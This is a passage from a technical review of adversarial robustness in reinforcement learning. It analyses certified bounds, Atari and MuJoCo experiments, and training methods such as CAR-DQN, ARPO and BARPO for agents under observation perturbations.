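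Returns in this setting lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is vacuous once the adversary can change the action probabilities in any state by more than about 1%. Zhang and colleagues' training penalty uses a different measure of the change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which must stay below about 0.0002 to guarantee that the probabilities change by less than 1%. If a policy is deterministic and a permitted perturbation changes its action in any state, the distance between the two action distributions is 1 and the bound is 19,802. The actual loss was 4 for the point that tries to stay near 0.

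The number is so large because the theorem must cover environments where every wrong action is fatal. In such an environment, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step loses about half of all it could lose. The bound based on $L$ weights each mistake by how much return it loses in the given environment, but computing it requires $Q^*$. Zhang and colleagues' bound requires only the policy and the size of the rewards, so it can be used in training. But it bounds only the return lost to the attack, which is zero for any constant policy, so it can't show whether robustness lowers nominal return.

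### Certificates for trained agents

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, apply the same constant $\alpha$ to pruning, which sets some of a neural network's weights to zero. They bound the policy's loss under attack by $\alpha c\tilde L\varepsilon$, where $c$ depends on the type of policy. The factor $\tilde L$ is a product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices, and it limits how strongly the network's output can react to its input. Setting a weight to zero never enlarges any of these matrices, so pruning can't increase the bound.

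Pruning can increase the actual loss. Suppose a network has two units that cancel out, so that its output is $3x-3x$ and an adversary who changes $x$ has no effect on it. If pruning removes one of the units, the output becomes $3x$ or $-3x$, which the adversary can change, even though $\tilde L$ has gone down. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that pruning never makes a policy less robust. The bound is also very loose. For the simulated robot Hopper, Pedley and colleagues use $\varepsilon=0.075$. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1 and action noise with a standard deviation of 1, the bound is informative only if $\tilde L$ is below about 0.34.

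They also derive an upper bound on how far a pruned policy under attack can fall short of a reference policy that isn't attacked. It is the sum of the unpruned policy's nominal shortfall, a limit on the loss from pruning, and the robustness bound for the pruned network. They describe this as a fundamental trade-off, but an upper bound doesn't imply that any loss must occur.

Pedley and colleagues' experiments are more informative. Removing 30–50% of the weights on Hopper and Walker2d, and 50–70% on HalfCheetah, gave the best balance between return with and without an attack. At these pruning levels, return under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of an unpruned, robustly trained agent, and nominal return stayed at 95% or more of its level before pruning. The researchers chose these levels because they scored best, which biases the result upward. Still, such large gains under attack with so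 little loss of nominal return suggest that the unpruned agents were well short of the best achievable trade-off.

A certificate can also guarantee a minimum return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) adds random noise to each observation before the agent acts on it, so a small shift by the adversary only slightly changes the distribution of observations the agent receives. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, a shift of 0.05 changes that distribution by at most 38% in total variation. If the adversary shifts one observation, the expected return can therefore fall by at most 38% of the range between the best and worst possible returns. For a shift of 0.2, the bound on this loss is 95% of the range.

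Li, Panda and Xiang extend such certificates to agents that dislike variable returns. Instead of the expected return they bound

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big]\approx\mathbb E[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[R],\qquad\beta<0,$$

where $R$ is the return and a more negative $\beta$ means greater aversion to risk. They trained agents with different values of $\beta$ on a simulated lunar lander, a pole-balancing task and a machine-replacement problem. As risk aversion in training increased, the certified floor first rose and then fell, because the policies became too cautious. This happened even when they measured the floor by plain expected return. Caution thus helps a guarantee only up to a point, since an agent that earns little can't guarantee much.

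These certificates cover a weaker adversary than the one in an SA-MDP. Their adversary has a single budget for the whole episode, and the derivation assumes that the adversary uses the entire budget on the first observation. The certificates also apply to the policy with added noise, which may have a lower return than the original policy.

### Choosing perturbations by the return they cost

All these bounds assume a fixed $\varepsilon$, usually the same for every sensor and in every state. In *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) show that errors of the same size can have very different effects depending on the sensor. They trained an ordinary agent on Hopper, where its reward was 3,548 per episode, and then added a constant error of 0.4 to one sensor at a time. An error in the torso's angle made no noticeable difference, but an error in its height reduced the reward to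 1,094 and an error in its angular velocity reduced it to 415.

Chen and colleagues therefore reverse the problem by fixing a tolerance, in units of discounted return, and looking for the largest perturbations that reduce a given policy's return by no more than that. Their size can differ between sensors and states. The method starts from an exact formula that adds up the loss from each wrong action over the states the agent visits under attack. Those states are hard to predict, so the method uses the states visited without an attack and adds a penalty for perturbations that change the policy's behaviour a lot.

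They tested 48 combinations of three simulated robots, four training methods and four tolerances. In 77% of them, none of four attacks caused a loss above the tolerance. The penalty was essential. On HalfCheetah, with a tolerance of 20, an ordinary agent lost 17 with the penalty and 285 without it. The states an agent visits without an attack were a poor guide to its losses under attack, as with the point that the adversary trapped near 0. Even with the penalty, some losses exceeded the tolerance, including a loss of 128 on Walker2d with a tolerance of 40.

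A small loss in discounted return can also accompany a large loss in undiscounted reward. On Hopper, with a tolerance of 40, one robustly trained agent lost at most 31 in discounted return, but its undiscounted reward per episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198. Most of that loss came late in the episode, where $\gamma=0.99$ gives it little weight, so a robot can fall over halfway through an episode and still lose little discounted return.

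## Controlled experiments on Atari games and simulated robots

The bounds on lost return are too loose to predict what a robust agent gives up in a video game or on a simulated robot, so researchers train agents and compare them. Li and colleagues did this in 2025 to test two claims from their theory. The first is that an agent can become robust without losing nominal return. The second is that ordinary agents are fragile because training reduces their average Bellman error without limiting the largest one. (The Bellman error is the gap between a network's estimate of an action's value and the value that the Bellman equation derives from it.)

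### Four Atari games

The agents played Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. They saw one greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, and during training an adversary could shift each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. Every robust agent started from the same ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), which Zhang and colleagues had trained for 6 million steps, and then trained for another 4.5 million steps with its own method.

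Three of the methods already existed. SA-DQN (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) penalises changes of action within $B(s)$. RADIAL-DQN (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2021) computes how far a perturbation could move the estimated value of each action, and penalises any overlap between the chosen action's range and the other actions' ranges. WocaR-DQN (Liang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the worst-case value during training and includes it in the training target.

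For each step in a training batch, Li and colleagues' own method, CAR-DQN, searches the permitted observations for the one where the value estimate is furthest from the Bellman target, and reduces the error there. It gives more weight to steps with larger errors and has no separate penalty. The search can use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the error and may miss the maximum. It can also use a convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on the error, though this limit may be higher than the true maximum.

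The table gives average scores over 50 episodes, first without an attack and then under a ten-step PGD attack of size 1/255. All the robust agents in the table used the convex relaxation.

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 |
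| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 1,350 / 1,348 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 46,224 / 45,990 | 43,686 / 45,636 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

Without an attack, CAR-DQN scored about 7,900 points higher on RoadRunner than the ordinary network, and the attack didn't lower its score. Robust training therefore doesn't have to produce an agent that scores below the ordinary one. Results for RADIAL-DQN on BankHeist and RoadRunner had already shown this.

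Like the gains that Zhang and colleagues found in 2020, this means that ordinary training fell short of the best possible return. It doesn't show that the nominal cost $C$ is zero, because the best possible RoadRunner score could be far above 49,398, and a policy with the best worst-case return might still have to score below that maximum.

The most controlled comparison is between CAR-DQN and SA-DQN when both use PGD, because they then share a starting network and all their training settings. Replacing SA-DQN's loss with CAR-DQN's raised the RoadRunner score from 33,380 to 49,700 without an attack and from 20,482 to 43,286 under the PGD attack. On BankHeist, the scores rose from 1,249 to 1,307 and from 966 to 1,243. SA-DQN's robustness therefore did not require its lower nominal scores, since CAR-DQN started from the same network and scored higher both with and without the attack.

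Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN use a penalty to preserve whichever action the network currently ranks highest, which makes a mistaken choice harder to correct. CAR-DQN instead pulls the estimates for perturbed frames towards the Bellman target. In learning curves over five random seeds, the nominal scores of SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN on BankHeist and of RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner decline noticeably during training. These declines fit the explanation but don't isolate the cause, because the methods also differ in other ways.

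Part of CAR-DQN's advantage over the ordinary network may come from longer training, since it trained for 10.5 million steps in total and the ordinary network for 6 million. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained a network on the ordinary average error, and it scored 43,795 on RoadRunner without an attack. If that network had the same extra training as CAR-DQN, the extra training accounts for about 2,300 points of the 7,900-point advantage. Each average score has a standard error of about 1,000 points, so this estimate is very rough.

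### A certificate for Pong

The Pong results support a stronger conclusion because the best possible score is known and one agent's robustness is supported by proof as well as attack results. Li and colleagues also report the share of frames in which a convex relaxation proves that no permitted perturbation can change the agent's action. For SA-DQN on Pong, this share is 1.000. Since an adversary can't change any of this agent's actions, it can't affect the game, and the agent's worst-case score is also 21, the highest possible.

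The argument that limited the nominal cost in smooth environments works for any policy $\pi$:

$$C\le J^*-J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi).$$

In Pong the right side is 21 − 21 = 0. Robustness to perturbations of 1/255 therefore requires no loss of points, at least to the accuracy of 50 episodes and a certification rate rounded to three decimals. (Discounted return also depends on how quickly the agent wins, which the score doesn't show.)

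The certificates are less complete on RoadRunner, where they cover 99.4% of frames for RADIAL-DQN but only 76.0% for CAR-DQN. Whether CAR-DQN's higher score under attack reflects robustness therefore depends more on whether the attacks were strong enough. CAR-DQN with the PGD search has a certified share of zero in all four games, but the relaxation may be too loose for a network that didn't train with it, so a share of zero doesn't mean an attack would succeed.

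### Four simulated robots

The second set of experiments used the robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agents control continuous forces and learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. CAR-PPO adds a term to the usual objective that evaluates each update at the nearby observation where it would do worst, and again gives more weight to the worst steps. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two.

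Because results vary so much between training runs, Li and colleagues trained 17 agents for each setting and reported the median one, chosen by its return without an attack and under four attacks that require relatively little computation. They then tested only that agent against SA-RL and PA-AD, two computationally intensive attacks in which the attacker learns by reinforcement. The table gives the nominal return and then the lowest return under any of the six attacks. The CAR-PPO agents used PGD.

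| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,711 / 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,622 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,755 / 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 5,053 / 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

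On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO matched ordinary PPO when neither was attacked, and it lost only 4% of its return under the worst of the six attacks. On Ant, its return without an attack was 352 lower than PPO's. Li and colleagues (December 2025) report PPO's return on Ant as 5,381 ± 1,308, so a gap of 352 between two individual agents is weak evidence that robustness lowers nominal return.

Comparing robust methods with each other is more informative, because $C$ depends on the robot and the perturbation set, not the method. Without an attack on Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO's return was 2,091 lower than PPO's, while CAR-PPO's was higher than PPO's. Under the worst attack, CAR-PPO's return was ten times RADIAL-PPO's. RADIAL-PPO's loss was therefore not necessary for the robustness it achieved. Someone who tested only RADIAL-PPO might have taken that loss as evidence of a trade-off.

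CAR-PPO still lost 55% of its return under the worst attack on Hopper and 38% on Ant. The alignment theorem doesn't cover continuous actions, and the experiments don't show whether better training could remove the losses.

The CAR-PPO results also depend heavily on a setting $\lambda$, which controls how strongly the training favours the worst steps. With PGD on Walker2d, three values of $\lambda$ gave these results:

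| $\lambda$ | Nominal return | Return under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,247 | 1,098 |
| 100 | 4,755 | 4,303 |
| 1,000 | 3,400 | 1,362 |

With a different search method on the same robot, a $\lambda$ of 100 was the worst of the three values, giving a return of 3,649 without an attack and 650 under the worst attack. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues report two CAR-PPO agents per robot, one for each search method. For seven of these eight agents, the $\lambda$ used was the one with the highest return under the worst attack. Choosing $\lambda$ with the same attacks used in the final evaluation makes the results look better than a fresh test would. Li and colleagues also tuned the older methods, but the comparison on Walker2d could easily have come out differently with another $\lambda$, since at 10 or 1,000 CAR-PPO's nominal return would have been more than a quarter below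 PPO's.

### Which ingredient makes the agents robust

To test whether the largest error matters, Li and colleagues trained networks to minimize three different measures of the Bellman error. The $L^1$ measure averages the errors, $L^2$ squares them first so that large ones count for more, and $L^\infty$, which they approximated with CAR-DQN, takes the largest. The networks trained on $L^1$ and $L^2$ generally collapsed under attack, but those trained with CAR-DQN didn't. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that robustness requires controlling the largest error.

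The comparison changes two things at once, however. CAR-DQN searches around each state for a bad observation, and it also gives more weight to the worst steps in the batch. The $L^1$ and $L^2$ networks do no search. A second experiment in the same paper helps to separate the two, because it varies the weights while keeping the search. If $e_i$ is the largest error that the search finds for step $i$, the weight on that step is

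$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{e_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{e_j/\lambda}}.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the step with the largest error, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the loss becomes an unweighted average over the batch.

| Training loss | Search around each state | Weight within the batch | Freeway, nominal / PGD attack | RoadRunner, nominal / PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
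| $L^1$ | No | Equal | 33.9 / 0.0 | 43,795 / 0 |
| $L^2$ | No | More on large errors | 21.8 / 21.7 | 30,620 / 0 |
| CAR, $\lambda=\infty$ | Yes | Equal | 31.5 / 30.9 | 40,890 / 36,760 |
| CAR, $\lambda=1$ | Yes | More on large errors | 33.3 / 33.2 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
| CAR, $\lambda=0$ | Yes | Only the largest error | 31.6 / 31.5 | 25,160 / 24,540 |

The first and third rows both average over the batch and differ mainly in the search. On RoadRunner, adding the search raises the score under attack from 0 to 36,760, or 76% of the score at $\lambda=1$. The share is 93% on Freeway and 97% on BankHeist, and in Pong the agent scores 20.7 out of 21. Most of the robustness therefore comes from searching near each state. Weighting the worst steps more heavily helps further, particularly on RoadRunner, but putting all the weight on the single worst step halves the score there. Li and colleagues attribute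 that drop to wasted data, since the network then learns from only one step per batch.

Results from the older methods also suggest that an agent can become robust without training on the worst step in each batch. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN combine an ordinary averaged Bellman error with a penalty that depends on nearby observations, and both scored about 45,000 on RoadRunner under the PGD attack.

Li and colleagues could reply that the search is part of controlling the largest error. A perturbed frame almost never occurs in the game, so an average over visited frames ignores it, while the largest error over all possible inputs includes it. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the experiment then supports a narrower recommendation, to control errors on the inputs an adversary can produce near the states the agent visits. Training a network on random perturbations and averaging over them would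 show whether including nearby inputs is enough, or whether training has to seek out the worst of them.

The robot experiments have the same gap. Li and colleagues compare CAR-PPO with agents labelled as using the average measure, but these are the ordinary PPO agents, which do no search. They report no CAR-PPO agent with equal weights, though some of their settings may come close. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, which they used with PGD on HalfCheetah, one step's loss must exceed another's by about 693 to get twice the weight. PPO implementations commonly rescale their estimates of how good each action was to a standard deviation of 1. If this one does, most steps in a batch get almost the same weight. The exceptions would be steps with bad actions that a perturbation makes far more likely, because PPO's clipping doesn't cap the loss in that case.

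### Larger perturbations and stronger attacks

Li and colleagues also tested the Atari agents on perturbations larger than those used in training. On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN outscored CAR-DQN by 42,162 to 28,588 under a PGD attack of size 3/255, and by 23,248 to 15,592 at 5/255. They attribute this to RADIAL-DQN's stricter penalty, which requires a safety margin between the chosen action and the others.

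Training both methods on larger perturbations reverses the order. In the table below, the attack is as large as the perturbations in training.

| Perturbation in training and attack | RADIAL-DQN, nominal / PGD attack | CAR-DQN, nominal / PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 46,224 / 45,990 | 49,398 / 49,456 |
| 3/255 | 34,656 / 35,082 | 47,348 / 43,578 |
| 5/255 | 35,160 / 34,826 | 42,545 / 39,235 |

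CAR-DQN's nominal score falls by about 6,900 from the first row to the last, roughly three standard errors. This is the closest the Atari experiments come to showing that more robustness lowers nominal return, but they don't establish whether the best robust policy itself scores lower at 5/255 or training has become harder. The second explanation seems more likely, because a shift of 5/255 is only 2% of a pixel's range, which is small compared with the changes a moving character makes.

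Scores under attack also depend on which attack is used, and the true worst-case score can only be lower than those measured. Li and colleagues used a second attack, MinBest, which like their PGD attack tries to make the agent's preferred action less likely. On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN with the PGD search scored 23,218 under a MinBest attack of size 5/255 and 2,574 under the PGD attack. But MinBest was stronger against RADIAL-DQN on BankHeist at the same size, where the agent scored 733 under MinBest and 1,093 under PGD.

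Both Atari attacks perturb each frame separately, without planning to lead the agent into a bad position later. Planning can make an attack much stronger. In the robot experiments on Walker2d, an attack that maximises the immediate change in the agent's action lowered ordinary PPO's return only from 4,622 to 4,507, whereas PA-AD, which learns from the whole episode, lowered it to 336. A planning attacker might also find weaknesses in the Atari agents. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) similarly describes earlier methods that only keep the policy smooth as insufficiently robust against stronger attacks.

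### Equal returns with and without an attack

Li and colleagues plot CAR-DQN's scores throughout training, and the curves with and without the PGD attack are nearly identical in all four games. They take this as support for the alignment theorem, but a constant policy would also produce nearly identical curves.

RADIAL-DQN's safety margin depends on a constant $c$, which is normally 0.5. When Li and colleagues set $c=0.75$, the agent averaged 3,992 on RoadRunner without an attack and had exactly the same average under both attacks at all three sizes. They suggest that the overly strict penalty had reduced the agent to a simple policy. The $L^2$ network may also have learned a simple policy on Freeway, since its score of about 22 with and without an attack is what one might expect if the chicken always walked forward, regardless of traffic.

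Equal returns are better evidence when they are high, but they show that an agent is near-optimal only if the best possible return is known, as in Pong. On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO's nominal return of 5,053 is about the same as PPO's, but one of Zhang and colleagues' recurrent agents reached 5,766 in 2021. If the simulator settings were the same, the best possible nominal return is at least 700 higher than CAR-PPO's. Even if 4,860 is CAR-PPO's true worst-case return, the inequality used for Pong shows only that $C$ is at most $J^*-4{,}860$, and this upper bound is itself at least 906.

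Returns can be equal even when robustness must lower nominal return, as with the car that always carries straight on, and they can differ when it need not, as with the positions between 0 and 1.

### Evidence from other groups

No outside group appears to have published a replication of the CAR results by October 2026, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. Li and colleagues have released their code and trained models. The PPO figures in their December 2025 paper are nearly identical to those in the earlier one, so its baseline is not a new test of the earlier results.

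Other groups have tested some of the comparison methods. In *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), Sun, Gao and Weng attacked RADIAL-DQN with PGD and PA-AD on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. Their own method, which adds random noise to observations and then removes it, beat RADIAL-DQN in most settings but not on RoadRunner, where it also needed robust training. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that RADIAL-DQN is hard to beat on that game. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) compares its agents with RADIAL and WocaR on Atari games and simulated robots, under attacks that include PA-AD. Neither study tests whether CAR-DQN keeps its nominal return under a stronger attacker.

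A replication would need many training runs as well as strong attacks. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trained agents to find routes without colliding, using PPO with adversarial perturbations and a smoothing term, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Average success under attack barely differed between seeds (94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%), but success in the worst test condition varied more (72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%). The robot comparison reports the strongest attacks on only one agent per setting, so it can't show how much its worst-case figures would vary between training runs.

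## Why training can lose return even when the optima coincide

On the same robot, one robust training method can produce an agent with nearly twice the nominal return of another, so at least part of the loss must come from training. In a December 2025 paper, accepted as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Li and colleagues tried to explain how this happens. They start from the 2024 alignment theorem, which four of the eight authors had also worked on. It states that in the ISA-MDP, where the adversary may show only observations that call for the same actions as the true state, the best policy is the same with and without an attack. The nominal cost $C$ is then zero, and any return that robust training loses comes from failing to find the best policy.

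### Where gradient training can stop

Standard policy optimisation (SPO) adjusts a policy network's weights $\theta$ to raise the nominal return $J(\pi_\theta)$, while adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO) adjusts them to raise the worst-case return $J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi_\theta)$. Both follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the objective fastest. Training can stop at any first-order stationary policy, where the gradient is zero and small changes no longer help. Such a policy may be a local maximum where the objective is far below its highest value.

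Li and colleagues prove that ARPO approaches a policy of this kind. After $K$ updates of the weights,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi_{\theta_k})\big\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}}+\frac{2L_{\theta\vartheta}^2\,\delta}{\mu}.$$

The left side is the average squared size of the gradient during training. On the right, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, $\Delta$ is the gap between the initial and the best worst-case return, and $L$ and $L_{\theta\vartheta}$ bound how quickly the gradients change. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. More updates don't reduce the second term, which depends on $\delta$, the inaccuracy of the search for the adversary's best reply.

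The theorem assumes that the gradients are bounded and smooth, that their noise is limited, and that small changes to the policy or the perturbations only slightly change which states and actions occur. It also assumes that an estimate of the return based on one sampled action is strongly convex in the perturbation, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ everywhere, so there is a single worst observation.

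The convexity assumption can't hold in a state where every action has a positive estimated return. It requires the return multiplied by the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strictly convex function of the perturbation, so each probability would have to be strictly convex too. But the probabilities always add up to one, and strictly convex functions can't have a constant sum. Subtracting a constant from all rewards can avoid this contradiction, but the assumption is still strong for a neural network. Li and colleagues concede that smoothness and convexity may not strictly hold for deep networks, and they present the proof as support for their argument, not as the main contribution.

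The theorem gives no reason to expect a lower return from ARPO than from SPO, because both converge to first-order stationary policies at the same rate. It does not establish whether either method finds the best policy.

### Standard and robust training on the robots

Li and colleagues built both methods on PPO and tested them on the four simulated robots from the earlier experiments. They again reported results for the median agent, including its lowest return under six attacks.

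| Robot | SPO, nominal | ARPO, nominal | Fall in nominal return | SPO, worst attack | ARPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 32% | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 55% | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | 72% | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | 68% | −3,107 | 1,648 |

(They give the fall on Walker2d as 56%, but the returns they print imply 55%.)

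ARPO had a higher worst-case return than SPO on every robot, but a much lower nominal return. SA-PPO, the older method that penalises changes of action under perturbation, had a higher nominal return than ARPO on all four robots and a higher worst-case return on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. On those three robots, a trade-off for greater robustness can't explain ARPO's low nominal return, because ARPO did worse than SA-PPO even on the worst-case return it was meant to maximise.

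On Hopper, an attack that uses value estimates to choose harmful observations instead raised an ARPO agent's return from 2,101 to 3,156. A small change in what the agent observed therefore increased its return by about half, which suggests that much better policies were close to the one it had learned.

ARPO's most extreme failure was on Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 348 numbers in each observation, compared with 11 for Hopper. Without an attack, ARPO earned 551 there and SPO earned 5,227. ARPO also earned less than SPO under each of the four attacks in this test, which didn't include the two learned attackers. In the usual version of the task, an agent gets about 5 points per step for staying upright, so a return of 551 suggests the ARPO agent fell over early in the episode.

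### A trap with two states

Li and colleagues attribute the low returns to the shape of the objective that ARPO maximizes. A policy's worst-case return is never above its nominal return, and it is far below it if the policy is fragile. Training on worst-case instead of nominal return therefore scores robust policies almost the same but fragile ones much lower. If the route from a poor robust policy to a good one runs through fragile policies, the objective now falls along the way, and gradient training can't get past the drop.

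Their example has two states, called low and high here, and two actions, called work and rest. In the low state, working gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to the high state with probability 0.3, while resting gives −0.1 and leads there with probability 0.01. In the high state, both actions give a reward of 0.5, and the agent stays there with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.01 if it rests. The discount factor is 0.9, each state is equally likely at the start, and the adversary can make either state look like the other to the agent.

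| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Work only in the high state | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Always rest | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Work only in the low state | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Working is optimal in both states, so the consistency assumption holds, and always working is the best policy with or without an attack.

Suppose training starts from a policy that always rests. SPO can improve this policy by making the agent work more often in the high state, which keeps it there longer. Once the agent works there more than about 78% of the time, working in the low state also raises the nominal return, because the agent is likely to stay in the high state after reaching it. Every step raises the nominal return, and training ends at the policy that always works.

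If the agent works only when it observes the high state, an adversary blocks the route by showing it the high state when it is in the low one, so it loses 0.45 in reward by working. When the agent reaches the high state, the adversary shows it the low one, so it rests and drops back. The agent can avoid this by working equally often after both observations, but its return first falls from −0.65 to about −0.94, when it works 34% of the time, and gets back to −0.65 only at about 63%. Any small change away from always resting therefore lowers the worst-case return, so ARPO can stop at that policy.

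Li and colleagues report that about a third of starting policies end up at this poor solution. The share depends on how training updates the policy. If training follows the exact gradient and the starting policies are spread evenly, a direct calculation gives about a quarter.

The example shows that an adversary can create traps in training. In an ordinary finite MDP, SPO has no such traps if it can adjust each action probability separately and every state is a possible start. If no small shift of probability in any state raises the return, the agent already takes the best action in every state, given what follows, so its policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. This argument fails under attack because changing the response to one observation changes what the agent does in every state where the adversary can show that observation.

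Li and colleagues add a geometric explanation that fits less well. They prove that in this example, the set of policies that lose nothing to an attack narrows to a single point, the policy that works about 78% of the time whatever it observes. Removing that policy would split the set in two. They infer that ARPO tends to have more isolated stopping points. But the worst-case return rises steadily as training passes through this point, and the valley that traps training is at 34%. Policies in the set aren't necessarily good either, since the set includes the worst policy of all, which works only in the low state.

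The example also does not show why SPO produces fragile agents, which is the other half of their account. SPO always finds the best robust policy in the example, so its fragility on the robots must come from something the example leaves out, such as the network's errors on observations that rarely or never occur in training.

### Replacing the strongest adversary

To keep the valleys from forming, Li and colleagues train against a different adversary. Their general scheme is

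$$\max_\theta\;J\big(\pi_\theta\circ\nu^\diamond(\theta)\big),\qquad \nu^\diamond(\theta)=\arg\max_{\nu}\,G(\pi_\theta,\nu),$$

which they call bilevel because one optimisation sits inside the other. The inner problem chooses the adversary by some criterion $G$, and the outer problem trains the policy against it. If the adversary always shows the true state, the scheme is SPO. If $G$ is minus the agent's return, it is ARPO.

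The Bellman-optimal policy solves the outer problem in the ISA-MDP for any choice of $G$, by the argument behind the alignment theorem. But the problem may also have other solutions if the adversary is weak. Under SPO, a policy that acts badly only on observations that never occur without an attack has the highest nominal return and can still be fragile.

In the version they recommend, BARPO (bilevel ARPO), the adversary picks the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

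$$\nu^\diamond(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

This adversary ignores rewards. To justify using it, Li and colleagues prove a theorem about an adversary that does consider them, and lowers the agent's value by $m$ small gradient steps on the observation. For small perturbations, the damage satisfies

$$V^\pi(s)-V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\;\ge\;\frac{2c}{m\,\lambda_{\max}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))\big)+\text{smaller terms},$$

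where $c$ is larger for more cautious steps and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the action probabilities react to the observation. If an adversary of this kind has changed the agent's behaviour a lot, it must also have done a lot of harm.

BARPO would need the converse to hold, that an observation chosen to change behaviour lowers return, but this can be false. In the two-state example, the KL adversary swaps the observations whenever the agent responds to them differently. If the agent works only in the low state, the swap makes it work only in the high state and raises its return from −2.09 to 0.22. In the robot tasks, the KL adversary closely resembles the attack that lowered ordinary PPO's return on Walker2d by only 3%.

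A weaker adversary can still make training easier. In the two-state example, training against the KL adversary amounts to solving the ordinary problem with the two observations swapped, so it reaches the policy of always working from any starting point.

BARPO's practical form, BAR-PPO, first runs the current policy without an attack and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average. For each visited state, it then searches for the observation with the largest KL divergence, using ten gradient steps with a little random noise. The training objective is PPO's usual objective at the true observation plus $\kappa$ times the same objective at the observation found by the search. Li and colleagues call the second term SPO guidance. When they update the network, they treat the adversary's choice as fixed, although it depends on the network's weights.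 The permitted perturbation grows from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training.

In the two-state example, guidance brings the trap back when $\kappa$ is between about 0.14 and 7. Near the policy that always rests, working more often in the high state raises the nominal return at a rate of 0.25 but lowers the return under the KL adversary at a rate of 1.82, so the combined objective falls if $\kappa$ is above about 0.14. Working more often in the low state raises the combined objective only if $\kappa$ is above about 7. Li and colleagues chose $\kappa$ from 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and the last two values are in the range with a trap. The trap in their example therefore can't explain why guidance helps on the robots.

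### Results with and without guidance

The table lists nominal return first, then the lowest return under the six attacks. ARPO with guidance adds the ordinary PPO objective to ARPO in the same way.

| Robot | ARPO | ARPO with guidance | BARPO without guidance | BARPO with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
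| HalfCheetah | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Changing only the adversary raised both nominal and worst-case return on every robot. On HalfCheetah, it multiplied nominal return by 2.6 and worst-case return by 3.1. The Humanoid agent's nominal return rose from 551 to 6,177 with the new adversary, and to 6,615 when guidance was also added.

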